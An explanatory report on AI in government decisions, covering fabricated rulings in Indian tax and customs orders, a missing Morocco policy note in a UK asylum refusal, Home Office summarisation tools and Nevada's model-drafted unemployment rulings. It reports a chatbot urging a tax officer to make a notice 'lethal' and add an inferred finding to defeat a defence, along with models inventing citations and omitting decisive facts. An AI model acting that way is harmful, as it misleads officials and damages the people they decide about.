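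The cause also matters for mistakes that are harder to see. Adé knew at once that the letter was wrong because she knows her own job. She would have been in a much weaker position if a model had misstated something in an official's assessment of her employer, or had left out a page of her reference letter and written a bland sentence about insufficient evidence. *Vavilov* helps applicants most when they can point to the fault, which is harder to do when a fluent letter hides it.

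Applicants cannot count on finding records of what happened. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, describes *Ocran* (2022), a challenge to a study permit refusal. The department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets or included them in the court's record, and it filed an affidavit to try to settle whether this made the record deficient. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and left the question open. The department's position is that Chinook stores no client data and that officers record their decisions in the main case system. Recording only the final decision may be adequate when a program just rearranges existing information. If a language model wrote text for the officer to read, that record would leave out the text, which is what Vukelic wanted to see.

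## An Indian tax order that cited rulings that do not exist

On 6 October 2025, about a year before a Canadian judge set aside the decision against Horvath, the Bombay High Court quashed a tax order that relied on three rulings that do not exist. Newspapers blamed AI, and the judges suspected it too, but the court did not find that anyone had used it.

### How 3.09 crore became 27.91 crore

The company KMG Wires declared an income of 3.09 crore rupees for the year (a crore is ten million), but the income tax department assessed it at 27.91 crore, or about $3.3 million. The assessing officer disallowed 2.16 crore of purchases and added 22.66 crore for loans from the company's directors, according to the judgment in *KMG Wires v National Faceless Assessment Centre*, reproduced in Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025). Bar and Bench's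 *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* calls the 27.91 crore a "tax demand", but it was the income to be taxed.

The officer disallowed the purchases mainly because the supplier, Dhanlaxmi Metal Industries, had supposedly not answered a notice about them. The department sent the notice on 4 March 2025 and wanted an answer by the next day. The supplier replied on 8 March with about 100 pages, confirming the sales and enclosing invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. This reply had been on file for 19 days when the officer issued the order.

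Under section 68 of the Income Tax Act 1961, an officer can treat money credited in a company's books as income if the company cannot explain it satisfactorily. For the directors' loans, the officer added to the company's income the "peak balance", the most that it owed its directors at any time in the year, including debt from before the year began. Suppose a company starts the year owing its directors 20 crore and borrows another 2 crore in May. Its peak balance is 22 crore, but it received only 2 crore that year.

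The officer cited three rulings to justify counting the opening balance. KMG's lawyer told the court that none of them existed, and that several High Courts, including the Bombay High Court itself, had held the opposite.

### Why the written order matters more when nobody meets

India introduced faceless assessment in 2019, largely to reduce bribery and harassment. Software assigns each case to officers who may be anywhere in the country. The taxpayer corresponds with them through a national centre and does not learn who they are. A separate verification unit makes enquiries, and any hearing takes place by video. After the assessment, the file goes to the taxpayer's local officer, known as the jurisdictional assessing officer.

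In an ordinary tax office, a company's accountant could ask the officer for a copy of an unfamiliar ruling, and the officer might then discover that it did not exist. KMG did not know whom to ask. Its whole understanding of its case came from the written order, including any mistakes in it.

The arrangement also made the mistake harder to explain afterwards. The local officer answered the court case, but under this system someone else normally writes the order. The local officer could admit that the supplier's reply "appears to be not taken into consideration", but would not necessarily know where the rulings came from. The judges said it was up to the national centre to show "from where such decisions were fetched", but their judgment does not record an answer.

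### What made the order unlawful

The judges held that the department had breached natural justice, the basic rules of a fair hearing. It had ignored the supplier's reply. It had also never shown KMG how it calculated the peak balance or sent the company a show-cause notice, which would have set out the proposed addition and invited a response. In the same passage, the judges criticised the citation of the three rulings, but they did not decide whether that alone would have defeated the order. The missing notice and calculation would probably have defeated the larger addition even if all three rulings had been real, so *KMG Wires* is weaker authority on invented rulings than its fame suggests.

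The judges remarked, on AI, that people now tend to rely heavily on "the results thrown open by the system". They said an officer with quasi-judicial functions, meaning one who decides a person's rights or liabilities after hearing their side, must cross-check such results and not rely on them blindly, because "otherwise mistakes like the present one creep in". They evidently thought AI was the likely cause, but the department had admitted only an "error", and nobody proved how it happened. A news agency report, ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025), quotes the court as calling the rulings "AI-generated", but the phrase does not appear in the judgment.

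KMG had already filed an ordinary tax appeal, and the department argued that it should pursue that appeal instead. The judges thought the facts justified intervening. They quashed the assessment, the demand for payment and a related penalty notice, and sent the case back. The officer had to issue a proper show-cause notice, hold a hearing and make a new order by the end of 2025. The judges expressed no view on whether KMG owed the tax.

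The court also required the department to give KMG at least seven days' notice of any ruling it meant to rely on. This safeguard is effective and takes little effort. The taxpayer's lawyer has every reason to look up each ruling, and can report any they can't find before the officer decides instead of after months of litigation.

### The speaking order

The new order also had to address everything KMG had submitted and be a "speaking order", the Indian term for one that states its reasons. Indian law is stricter about giving reasons than English law. In *S.N. Mukherjee v Union of India* (1990), India's Supreme Court held that authorities with quasi-judicial functions must record their reasons unless legislation excuses them. It had already said in a customs case, *Siemens Engineering* (1976), that a pretence of giving reasons does not satisfy the requirement.

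That warning applies to an order with invented authorities, which can look better reasoned than one without them. Because it contains arguments and citations, a reader who does not look them up may think the officer has researched the law thoroughly. Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* (2026) argues that an invented judgment "obscures the basis of the decision" and leaves the affected person unable to answer it. An article on TaxTMI, an Indian tax site, suggests that an order may count as "non-speaking" if an officer uses fictitious or unrelated rulings to dismiss a taxpayer's arguments.

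### Can the department take the rulings out?

The department's lawyer told the court that the local officer had already corrected the error in a rectification order of 22 September 2025, and that the addition for the loans was right anyway. Indian tax law lets officers amend an order to correct an obvious mistake. But the department did not produce the rectification order in court, and KMG's lawyer said it did not resolve the company's complaints. The judges quashed the assessment without discussing whether such a correction could ever be enough.

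The effect of a false citation depends on what it contributes to the order. If an officer gives the wrong page number for a real ruling that supports the point, the number can be corrected without harming the order. An order may also survive the removal of an invented ruling if the officer explained the statute properly and cited the ruling only as extra support. In a case brought by a public pension fund, the Delhi High Court said that an officer may rely on their own reading of the legislation, without a precedent for every conclusion, according to *Delhi HC Sets Aside CIT(A) Order for Relying on Hallucinated Judicial Citations* (Kanoi, 2026).

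KMG's order does not seem to have been like that. As the court described it, the officer relied on the three rulings to justify counting the opening balance. Without them, the order still adds 22.66 crore to the company's income but no longer explains why the opening balance belongs in that figure. The department could supply a new explanation, but since at least 1978 Indian courts have refused to let authorities defend their orders with reasons supplied afterwards.

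Anyone who corrects the order by deleting the rulings also assumes that the officer would have reached the same conclusion without them. An officer who had tried to look them up would have had to search for real rulings and, if KMG's lawyer was right, would have found ones against the department. Deleting the citations removes the evidence of the bad search but doesn't require anyone to search properly.

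The department had a stronger case on the purchases. Its lawyer pointed out that the verification unit had visited the supplier's address and found no such business operating there. A security guard said that someone had extracted copper on the site about a year and a half earlier. The officer had recorded this visit in the assessment order, so it was not a new reason. But the officer still had to weigh it against the 100 pages from the supplier.

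Later cases weaken the best argument for leaving such mistakes alone, which is that an appeal officer can look at the tax afresh and correct them. In the pension fund's case, the appeal officer cited six rulings that did not exist. According to Kanoi, the officer blamed a heavy workload and said that an inspector had supplied the citations, which nobody checked before they went into the order. The court's researchers could not find any of the rulings, and the judges sent for the printed law reports to make sure. The judges called an order founded on a nonexistent judgment a nullity.

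### The Supreme Court's stricter rule

The Supreme Court of India set a much stricter standard in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (July 2026). An insolvency tribunal had cited six rulings in a dispute over a company's guarantee. Three did not exist, and the paragraphs it attributed to the other three were not in those judgments. The appeal tribunal then listed all six in its own decision without noticing the errors.

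The judges held that a decision relying on AI-invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected the result directly or indirectly. Even "an iota" of such material, they said, is enough to have the decision set aside. They compared releasing it into the law to releasing methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

Two months later the court applied this rule to a government department. A customs officer in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya 425 crore rupees, about $48 million, for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones to pay a lower tariff. The High Court dismissed Gadiya's appeal. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), the Supreme Court of India's judges checked the rulings the officer had cited themselves. Some did not exist or had false citations, and some real rulings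 did not establish what the officer claimed. The judges set aside the penalty without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds, and ordered a different officer of the same rank to decide the case again.

Under this rule a department can no longer save an order by deleting the false rulings, because legally there is no order left to correct. This gives the rule a practical advantage over the Canadian approach in Horvath's case, where the judge weighed the nonexistent quotation along with other errors. Indian judges no longer have to guess how much a false ruling influenced an official, which a court usually cannot determine.

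But the rule is harsh if taken literally. An officer might cancel a mistaken tax demand for five good reasons and add one invented ruling, and the taxpayer would then lose a correct decision through no fault of their own. The judges also tied the rule to AI, although a ruling that a clerk made up or misremembered would do the same damage. In practice they have required little proof that AI was used. The appellant's lawyer in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* said only that the rulings were "probably" AI-generated, and the court treated this as established.

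### Real rulings used wrongly

Checking that a ruling exists does not show that it supports the order. In February 2026 the Gujarat High Court considered a tax official's rejection of four defences raised by a company called Marhabba Overseas. TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India* reproduces the interim order. The official had cited a Madras High Court ruling to reject the company's defence that the department had skipped a mandatory preliminary notice. The company's lawyer could find no such ruling, but found one with nearly the same name from another court, which had decided the point in the taxpayer's favour. Other citations led to real but irrelevant judgments about the classification of services and the meaning of a manufacturing process. The judges called the official's reasoning "flawed and deceptive" and thought it had come from AI-generated citations that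 nobody had read.

Courts have been less consistent about show-cause notices, which come before a decision. Tax Heal's *GST SCN based on Income Tax evidence valid* (2025) reproduces a Delhi judgment of November 2025 about a notice alleging that a clothing agent had hidden commission income. The judges checked the printed reports and found that one of the three cited rulings was correct, one did not exist and one concerned a different part of the Act. They still refused to quash the notice, because the agent could raise these errors in reply. They accepted that departments may use AI to analyse evidence and prepare summaries if someone verifies the results.

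In Punjab, by contrast, the High Court quashed a notice in July 2026 because the officer had uploaded it with a chatbot's closing suggestions still in the text, according to ThePrint's *Punjab & Haryana HC scraps GST dept notice with AI handprints* (2026). The chatbot had suggested that the officer reply "make it lethal", and that he or she add a finding that the company knew about the wrongdoing, "inferred from facts", to defeat its likely defence. It had also offered to turn the notice into a final order, although the notice was supposed to give the company a chance to answer first.

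This is far better evidence of AI use than anything in *KMG Wires*. Taxo.online's *AI Has No Statutory Authority* (2026) reports that the judges held that no statute authorises the use of AI to prepare such a notice. That went further than necessary, since tax statutes do not usually authorise templates or word processors either. The better objection is that the officer issued the notice apparently without reading it to the end.

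### Instructions to tax officers

The most detailed instructions came from a case in which the officer admitted using AI. A probationary tax officer in Gujarat had cancelled the registration of a business called Faiz Enterprise for goods and services tax, citing nonexistent and irrelevant rulings, and the business had lost its appeal within the department. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports that the officer apologised to the court, blamed inexperience and attended a training course on drafting with AI. On 18 August 2026, five days after the judges first raised the problem, the state's tax department issued instructions to its officers:

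- Check every ruling, statute, rule or circular found through AI against an official source before using it in an order.
- If the AI has paraphrased a ruling, find the original paragraph and reproduce it.
- Check that the ruling is still good law.
- Give reasons for rejecting any ruling the taxpayer cites.
- Write an order that shows the officer's own reasoning about the law and the facts.

The requirement to reproduce the paragraph is particularly useful because it would catch invented passages in real judgments, which a check of case names would miss, and it lets the taxpayer see whether the passage fits the case. The court wrote the instructions into its own order of 20 August and said that breaking them would be contempt of court.

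The instructions cover only Gujarat's state tax officers, but the officials in the KMG, Marhabba and diamond cases worked for the central government. The Week's *Ask justified specific questions from taxpayers during scrutiny CBDT to I-T officials* (2025) reports that India's income tax board told its officers in June 2025 to ask relevant and specific questions and to show "due application of mind" in their notices. This was general advice about scrutinising tax returns. The Supreme Court published draft rules on AI in June 2026, and Supreme Court Observer points out that they set up supervision for courts and tribunals but not for officials who decide cases inside departments. The Observer recommends that those officials record when AI has materially helped with research or drafting and what they did to check the result.

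The mistakes continued after the Supreme Court's July ruling. On 11 August 2026 a customs commissioner in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics, citing two Supreme Court judgments that appear in no database. When Quanta asked for copies, the department could not provide them. Joshi (2026), in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, reports that the department then agreed to have the order quashed and to reconsider the case.

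## British asylum decisions: machine summaries and a missing policy note

In July 2026, the month in which India's Supreme Court laid down its strict rule on invented precedents, a British judge faced a similar problem. The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, had cited a missing government note about Morocco when it refused a claim. By then, the ministry had given its asylum caseworkers two tools built on a language model. No evidence connects either tool with the Moroccan case. The tools carry a different risk, because they can leave out a fact before the caseworker has formed a view of the claim.

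### The missing note on Morocco

The claimant had left Morocco with her child. She described a forced marriage in childhood, rape and years of violence, and said that her husband, a powerful convicted criminal, might kill her if she went back. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, which summarises a Guardian report, the Home Office answered that women in her position could get enough protection in Morocco, and cited a Country Policy and Information Note dated July 2021 as proof.

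A Home Office team writes these notes, mainly for the officials who make asylum decisions or defend them on appeal (*Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)*, Home Office, 2026). The notes strongly influence decisions because a caseworker in Liverpool has few other ways to learn whether the Moroccan police protect women from violent husbands.

The Upper Tribunal judge found no trace of the note in public records, and the country policy team could not confirm that it had written one. He concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN [country policy and information note] has ever existed". The Home Office had first pointed to an archive, which did not contain the note. It then produced an unpublished internal document that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. That document contained no conclusion that Morocco was generally safe for women facing domestic violence or forced marriage,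 and it recorded widespread child marriage and the lack of an explicit offence of marital rape.

The judge thought the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". If AI had invented the note, he said, that was "an extremely serious failing", and he compared relying on it to relying on "bogus evidence". A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the point about AI, but said that officials assess every application individually on the latest evidence. Nobody has confirmed that the caseworker used AI. The judge based his suspicion on the text, which is weak evidence of authorship, as the dispute over British tax letters showed.

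A caseworker may instead have half-remembered the internal document and given it the title of a published one, although this would not explain why the letter presented Morocco as safe. Someone may also have adapted a paragraph from a refusal about another country. A chatbot asked to justify the refusal could easily have produced the citation too, because real country notes follow a regular pattern of country, topic and month.

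Whatever its origin, the false citation did a different kind of damage from an invented court ruling, because the country note was evidence rather than support for a legal argument. Claimants and their lawyers normally read the published note, quote the passages that help them and point to newer reports, but this woman had no note to read. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) describes the refusal as based on the supposed note, so the citation apparently mattered to the decision.

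The Home Office produced another document late. This came close to what the council tried in *Ermakov*, where it offered the court a new reason for refusing housing. Unlike Mr Ermakov, the claimant can still win on the facts, because a tribunal hearing an asylum appeal decides for itself whether the person needs protection. Her appeal was continuing in late July.

### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

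A caseworker deciding an asylum claim has to establish what happened to the claimant and what would happen if they went home. The main source for what happened is usually the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The country notes help the caseworker judge what would happen on return. The Home Office has introduced a tool for each source and describes both in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

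| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| What it works from | The transcript of the claimant's interview | Country notes and the Home Office's responses to requests for country information |
| What the caseworker sees | A short document summarising the interview | A chat window that answers typed questions, with references |
| What the caseworker must still do | Read all the evidence | Open the full note |
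| Date of full rollout | April 2026 | July 2025 |

The rollout dates come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published in October 2026. The later date is approximate, because the minister, Norris (2026), still described the summarising tool as "not yet fully operational" in *Asylum*, a written answer of 28 April. Open Rights Group identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released in 2024 and is now several generations old.

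Both tools write new text. An ordinary search engine would take the caseworker to a paragraph of the country note, whereas the policy tool paraphrases the note. The country notes are digests of reports by other organisations, so each answer condenses a text that has already lost some detail. If, according to a note, the police usually help women in cities but rarely in villages, a short answer about police protection could omit the part about villages.

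The policy tool's language model could in principle have invented the July 2021 note, but a caseworker who followed the instruction to open the full note would have found that it did not exist. The summarising tool is an even less likely source, because it works on interviews and reached most caseworkers only in spring 2026. The refusal is probably older than that, since the Upper Tribunal normally hears a case after a lower tribunal has decided it. An official could also have used a public chatbot, or no software at all.

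### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested the summaries in two of its decision-making units, for eight weeks in early summer 2024 and another eight in the autumn. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it each time. The caseworkers logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

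A separate pilot tested the policy tool between October and December 2024. The 50 caseworkers who used it logged 270 cases, and the 30 who didn't logged 214. The tool saved 37 minutes a case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision.

Quality assessors looked at a sample of decisions from each pilot and approved similar proportions with and without the tools. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. It did not give the sample sizes, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a small sample.

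Technical specialists also read every summary in that comparison before a caseworker could use it, and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. The time savings and the reassuring result on quality therefore come from summaries that specialists had already approved, a check that summaries in ordinary use do not get. The Home Office could have tested unfiltered summaries on closed cases without putting any claimant at risk, much as the tax authority has tested its own summarising program on finished enquiries.

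Campaigners focused on the 9%. In Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, Tim Squirrell of Foxglove, which campaigns for fair technology in public services, objected that almost one in ten of the tool's summaries had to be thrown away. But the specialists did catch those summaries. For ordinary use, the important figure is how many bad summaries a caseworker would miss, which nobody measured.

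The survey results come from very few people. After the first period, 26 of the 60 caseworkers replied. Of those, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Only six caseworkers replied after the second period, and the Home Office left their answers out. Thirty-nine caseworkers replied about the policy tool, and 79% of them were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, although just over half wanted to go on using it.

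The caseworkers' most common practical complaint was that a summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Some said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to look for the passages themselves. The designers had left references out of the pilot version to keep it technically simple, although these would have been the most useful part for a person trying to check the summary.

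### What checkers found after the rollout

Home Office specialists kept checking a few summaries after the tool entered general use. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's replies to freedom of information requests. Between April and July 2026, the specialists checked 203 summaries; 139 passed and 45 failed. The figures don't account for the other 19. Summaries that fail or raise a query go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

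Open Rights Group contrasts the 45 failures, 22% of the sample, with the 9% in the pilot. The comparison is not exact because the criteria differed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. Under the later marking form, a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it two or less for factual consistency. Counting only the 30 failures that the second reviewer confirmed gives a rate of about 15%, still higher than in the pilot. How the specialists chose the 203 cases is not public. If they picked cases that already looked doubtful, the 22% and 15% figures are both too high.

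EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's estimate that the specialists checked only 0.3% of cases. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, based on the department's usual monthly number. A random sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough failure rate for 70,000 summaries. But it cannot protect individual claimants, since nearly all the faulty summaries remain in use and nobody tells the caseworkers which ones they are.

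The marking form also has a gap where asylum claimants most need protection, because a summary that omits the decisive fact from the interview could pass. One of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. According to Illingworth, specialists score relevance, but a low score cannot make a summary fail. A specialist could still fail the summary as unhelpful for orientation, but could also pass it if it was short, accurate and readable.

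Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. So few reports could mean that caseworkers rarely notice omissions or have no time to report them, which is at least as likely as the summaries being good.

The policy tool now gets less checking than the summaries. A minister told MPs in April that experts were continuing to test the tool, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. By August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The Home Office logs the questions that caseworkers type, so a reviewer could at least see what they asked.

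It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated, according to EIN, that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, government priorities and the mix of cases could all explain these changes, so they are not evidence that the tools slow decisions down. But they do show that a saving of 23 minutes in a pilot is a poor guide to the length of the queue.

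### How an omission hides the grounds

Suppose a woman says on page 31 of her interview transcript that she reported her husband to the police, but the officer who took her statement was his cousin and told her to go home. The summary contains the accurate sentence "She reported the abuse once but did not pursue the complaint." The caseworker reads it, skims the transcript and refuses the claim because he concludes that she could have gone back to the police and so did not need to leave the country, and he gives that reason in the letter.

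Unlike the street trader, whose letter mentioned only a fire exit and gave a false account of the officer's reason, the asylum claimant gets a true account of the caseworker's reasons. If the caseworker had noted down his grounds when he decided, the note would match the letter. A judge who compared them would find nothing wrong, even though the result depended on the omission of the cousin, whom neither document mentions.

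The woman knows that she mentioned the cousin, so she will probably assume, wrongly, that the caseworker did not believe her. She may spend months trying to prove that the two men are related, when she only needed to point to page 31. A claimant can much more easily spot a false statement in the letter itself, like the robot panels in Adé's refusal.

Claimants can correct the transcript of their interview but do not see the summary, although they are the people most likely to notice what is missing from it. Caseworkers can tell that something is missing only by reading the transcript closely, and once they have done that they do not need the summary.

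Omissions can also make a truthful person seem inconsistent, and caseworkers often reject claims for inconsistency. If a claimant says that soldiers came "in about March, before the rains", and this is shortened to "in March", a later mention of early April looks like a contradiction. In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Open Rights Group adds that much of the model's training data comes from English-language and Western sources, which could make it worse at summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the Home Office's tool. In the pilot, the department found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and had too few cases to examine all the other groups.

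### Whether the official must read the material

The duty to give reasons does not fully address this problem, because the caseworker in the example gave his reasons. A more relevant rule of administrative law is that when legislation requires officials to consider something, they must know what is in it.

The best-known case on this is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), in which Australia's Federal Court reviewed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women had objected that the bridge would damage places central to beliefs that only women could know about. The minister, Robert Tickner, had a legal duty to consider a report on the matter and the representations attached to it. Some of the women's evidence was in sealed envelopes marked for women only. Because of the marking, Tickner did not read the contents, though a woman on his staff did.

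The judges held that the ban was invalid. They said that considering a representation takes "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Tickner could give the women's evidence as much or as little weight as he thought right, but first he had to know what it was. It made no difference to the ruling that he had not been lazy or dishonest, or that his colleague may have read the pages with great care, because Parliament had given the task to him.

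An earlier Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), deals with summaries directly. A mining company had written to the government to correct the impression that a proposed grant of Aboriginal land would do it little harm. Officials left the correction out of their summary for a new minister, who then approved the grant. The High Court held the decision unlawful. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read every paper and may rely on a summary, and that nobody can complain if it leaves out something trivial. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he was bound to consider has not considered that fact. English judges cited this reasoning in 2005, when the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that the law treats ministers as knowing everything their officials know.

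Under that approach, the caseworker must consider the fact about the cousin, regardless of whether a person or a program left it out of the summary. Norris, the Home Office minister, said in written answers in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks include whether they considered all the documents. A caseworker who does read everything satisfies *Tickner*, even if the summary omits a fact.

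Illingworth thinks this answer conflicts with the claimed benefit. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The argument is strong but not conclusive. People read a long text faster if they already know its outline, and some caseworkers in the pilot used the summary to refresh their memory. The Home Office could settle the question by recording how long caseworkers keep the transcript open and which pages they reach. Australian judges relied on similar evidence in *Carrascalao* (2017), when they held that a minister who had at most 43 minutes for two long visa files could not have considered both properly.

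No caseworker interviewed after the pilot thought that the summary had influenced a decision. But few people would notice such an influence, and the question concerned only what the caseworkers had read, so they could not have reported being influenced by something the summary left out.

Asylum caseworkers' working conditions do not encourage slow reading. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report on decisions in 2025, found that the asylum units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. These modest targets required three quarters of interviews and decisions to get one of the two best scores. Tuckett blames hurried recruitment, compressed training and managers' emphasis on output, among other causes. Inexperienced caseworkers with a daily target have good reason to trust a clear summary, but they are also the least able to tell which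 details of an interview matter.

### Colleagues have always written summaries

An official defending the tool could reply that government has always relied on summaries. Ministers decide from short submissions, judges have clerks, and a country note saves the caseworker from reading hundreds of reports. In the Canadian immigration case *Baker*, the officer who refused the application had relied on a junior colleague's notes. People also omit things because they are bored, prejudiced or eager to please their boss, and a language model does not tire partway through a long document. If a faulty human summary does not make the whole practice of using summaries unlawful, it is hard to see why a faulty machine summary should.

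This is largely right as a point of law, and *Peko-Wallsend* supports it. It also exposes a gap in the evidence, because the critics have no failure rate for summaries by human officials. To compare the two, someone would have to give the same transcripts to experienced caseworkers and to the tool, then have specialists mark both sets of summaries blind. The tool might well do better, particularly with a current model in place of GPT-4o.

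But the comparison with a colleague does not fit the British tool very well. In the pilot, caseworkers without the tool read the transcript themselves, with no colleague's summary, so the tool added a summary where the decision-maker had worked directly from the claimant's words. Ministers rely on summaries because they have thousands of decisions to make and officials to make most of them. That reason applies less to asylum caseworkers, who are the officials making those decisions.

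A colleague's summary is also easier to question. The court in *Baker* could read the junior officer's notes, and the officer could have explained any omissions under questioning. A caseworker can ask a language model why it left something out, but it will compose an answer after the event, with no record of a choice to draw on. If the Home Office keeps each summary with the transcript, a judge can instead compare the two and see that the summary omits the cousin.

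A fault in a national tool can also affect far more cases than one careless official can. If the tool's instructions give too little weight to what happened to a claimant's relatives, for example, thousands of summaries may omit those facts. A uniform fault like this is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because the department can change one set of instructions and review the affected cases. The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions, so outsiders cannot look for such a fault.

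### Whether claimants must be told

The Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses the tools. In an April 2026 written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or software, and that this "has not changed with the incorporation of AI elements". Turley confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told".

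Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, think this silence is probably unlawful. They wrote an 84-page legal opinion for Open Rights Group, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), which the group published in March. Their argument has several parts:

- **Fairness.** People need to know what material an official is using against them if they are to answer it.
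- **Data protection.** A summary of an interview contains personal information, often of the most sensitive kind, and claimants cannot have mistakes corrected in a document they do not know about.
- **Equality.** Public bodies must consider how their practices affect different groups, and the tools may not meet that duty.
- **The government's own guidance.** The AI Playbook, written for British departments, calls for openness about the use of AI and for considering alternatives first.

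A campaigning organisation commissioned this advice, and no court has ruled on it. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents the opinion as opening the way for claimants to bring challenges. Bringing one would be difficult, though, because without a notice a claimant cannot easily show that the tool was used in her case.

The fairness argument is strongest if the caseworker relied on the summary and weakest if he read the whole transcript. Then he used the applicant's own words, which she had already had a chance to correct, and a summary he also glanced at resembles his private notes. The Home Office relies on this view of the tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI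 only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. The department also says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality.

The data protection argument depends less on what the caseworker read, and it leads to a better remedy than a notice. A copy of the summary would have shown the woman in the example that it left out the cousin, which a line about AI at the foot of the letter would not have done. If she had received the copy before the decision, she could have corrected the summary in one sentence. Sending it would take some time and might require an interpreter, which would use up part of the 23 minutes.

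### Who has examined the tools

Almost all the public evidence about the tools comes from the Home Office itself, partly because MPs and campaigners kept asking for it. Answering for the department in April, Tapp (2026) could not confirm in *Asylum* whether it would publish its data protection assessments. The department later released them with passages removed. In June the Information Commissioner upheld the Home Office's refusal to release more information about how it had evaluated the pilots. In that decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), the Commissioner accepted two exemptions, one for government policy still in development and one for information that others supplied in confidence.

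Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered their own summarising tools. Illingworth reports that the Home Office says development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The department has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. But it has given them to every asylum caseworker in the country, which is hard to reconcile with that reason.

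Sara Alsherif of Open Rights Group recommends suspending both tools and asking the independent advisers who already review the Home Office's country notes to also review AI summaries of that material. Those advisers would be well placed to judge whether an answer about the police in Morocco left out something important. The borders inspector may examine the tools first. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate had already found the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools to be "varied", and that it asked Open Rights Group for information in autumn 2026 while choosing its subjects for the following year. The inspectorate would not confirm whether it was considering an inspection.

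## Nevada's unemployment appeals: the model drafts the decision and its reasons

In Nevada, a language model run by Google recommends who should win an unemployment appeal and drafts the ruling, including the reasons. British asylum caseworkers, by contrast, still decide the claim and write the letter themselves, even when software has summarised the interview. The Nevada draft goes to a state official called a referee, who signs or changes it. The referee held the hearing, so she is better placed to catch mistakes than someone who has read only a summary. Whether she catches them depends largely on how long she spends on the draft and how much she already trusts it.

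### From the hearing to the signed ruling

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) pays unemployment benefits and hears appeals against its own decisions on them. Two press reports, Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, describe the procedure:

1. The referee holds a hearing by video, where both sides give evidence.
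2. Software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. The model receives the transcript and the documents. A search program adds passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation.
4. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim, with its own analysis.
5. The referee checks the findings and the cited law. If she agrees, she signs. If she disagrees, she revises the ruling, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

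Investigating discrepancies is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it makes disagreeing with the draft more trouble for the referee than agreeing. It also misses every case in which the referee signed a wrong draft.

Suppose a hotel dismisses a cleaner, Ms Ortega, for missing three shifts. She says she phoned her supervisor each morning to say she was ill, and the supervisor says nobody phoned. Nevada refuses benefits to workers dismissed for misconduct, so her appeal depends on whom the referee believes. A referee who writes the ruling herself may notice, halfway through, that nobody asked for the hotel's phone records, but she has less reason to notice if she starts from a finished draft.

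### Delays and conflicting claims

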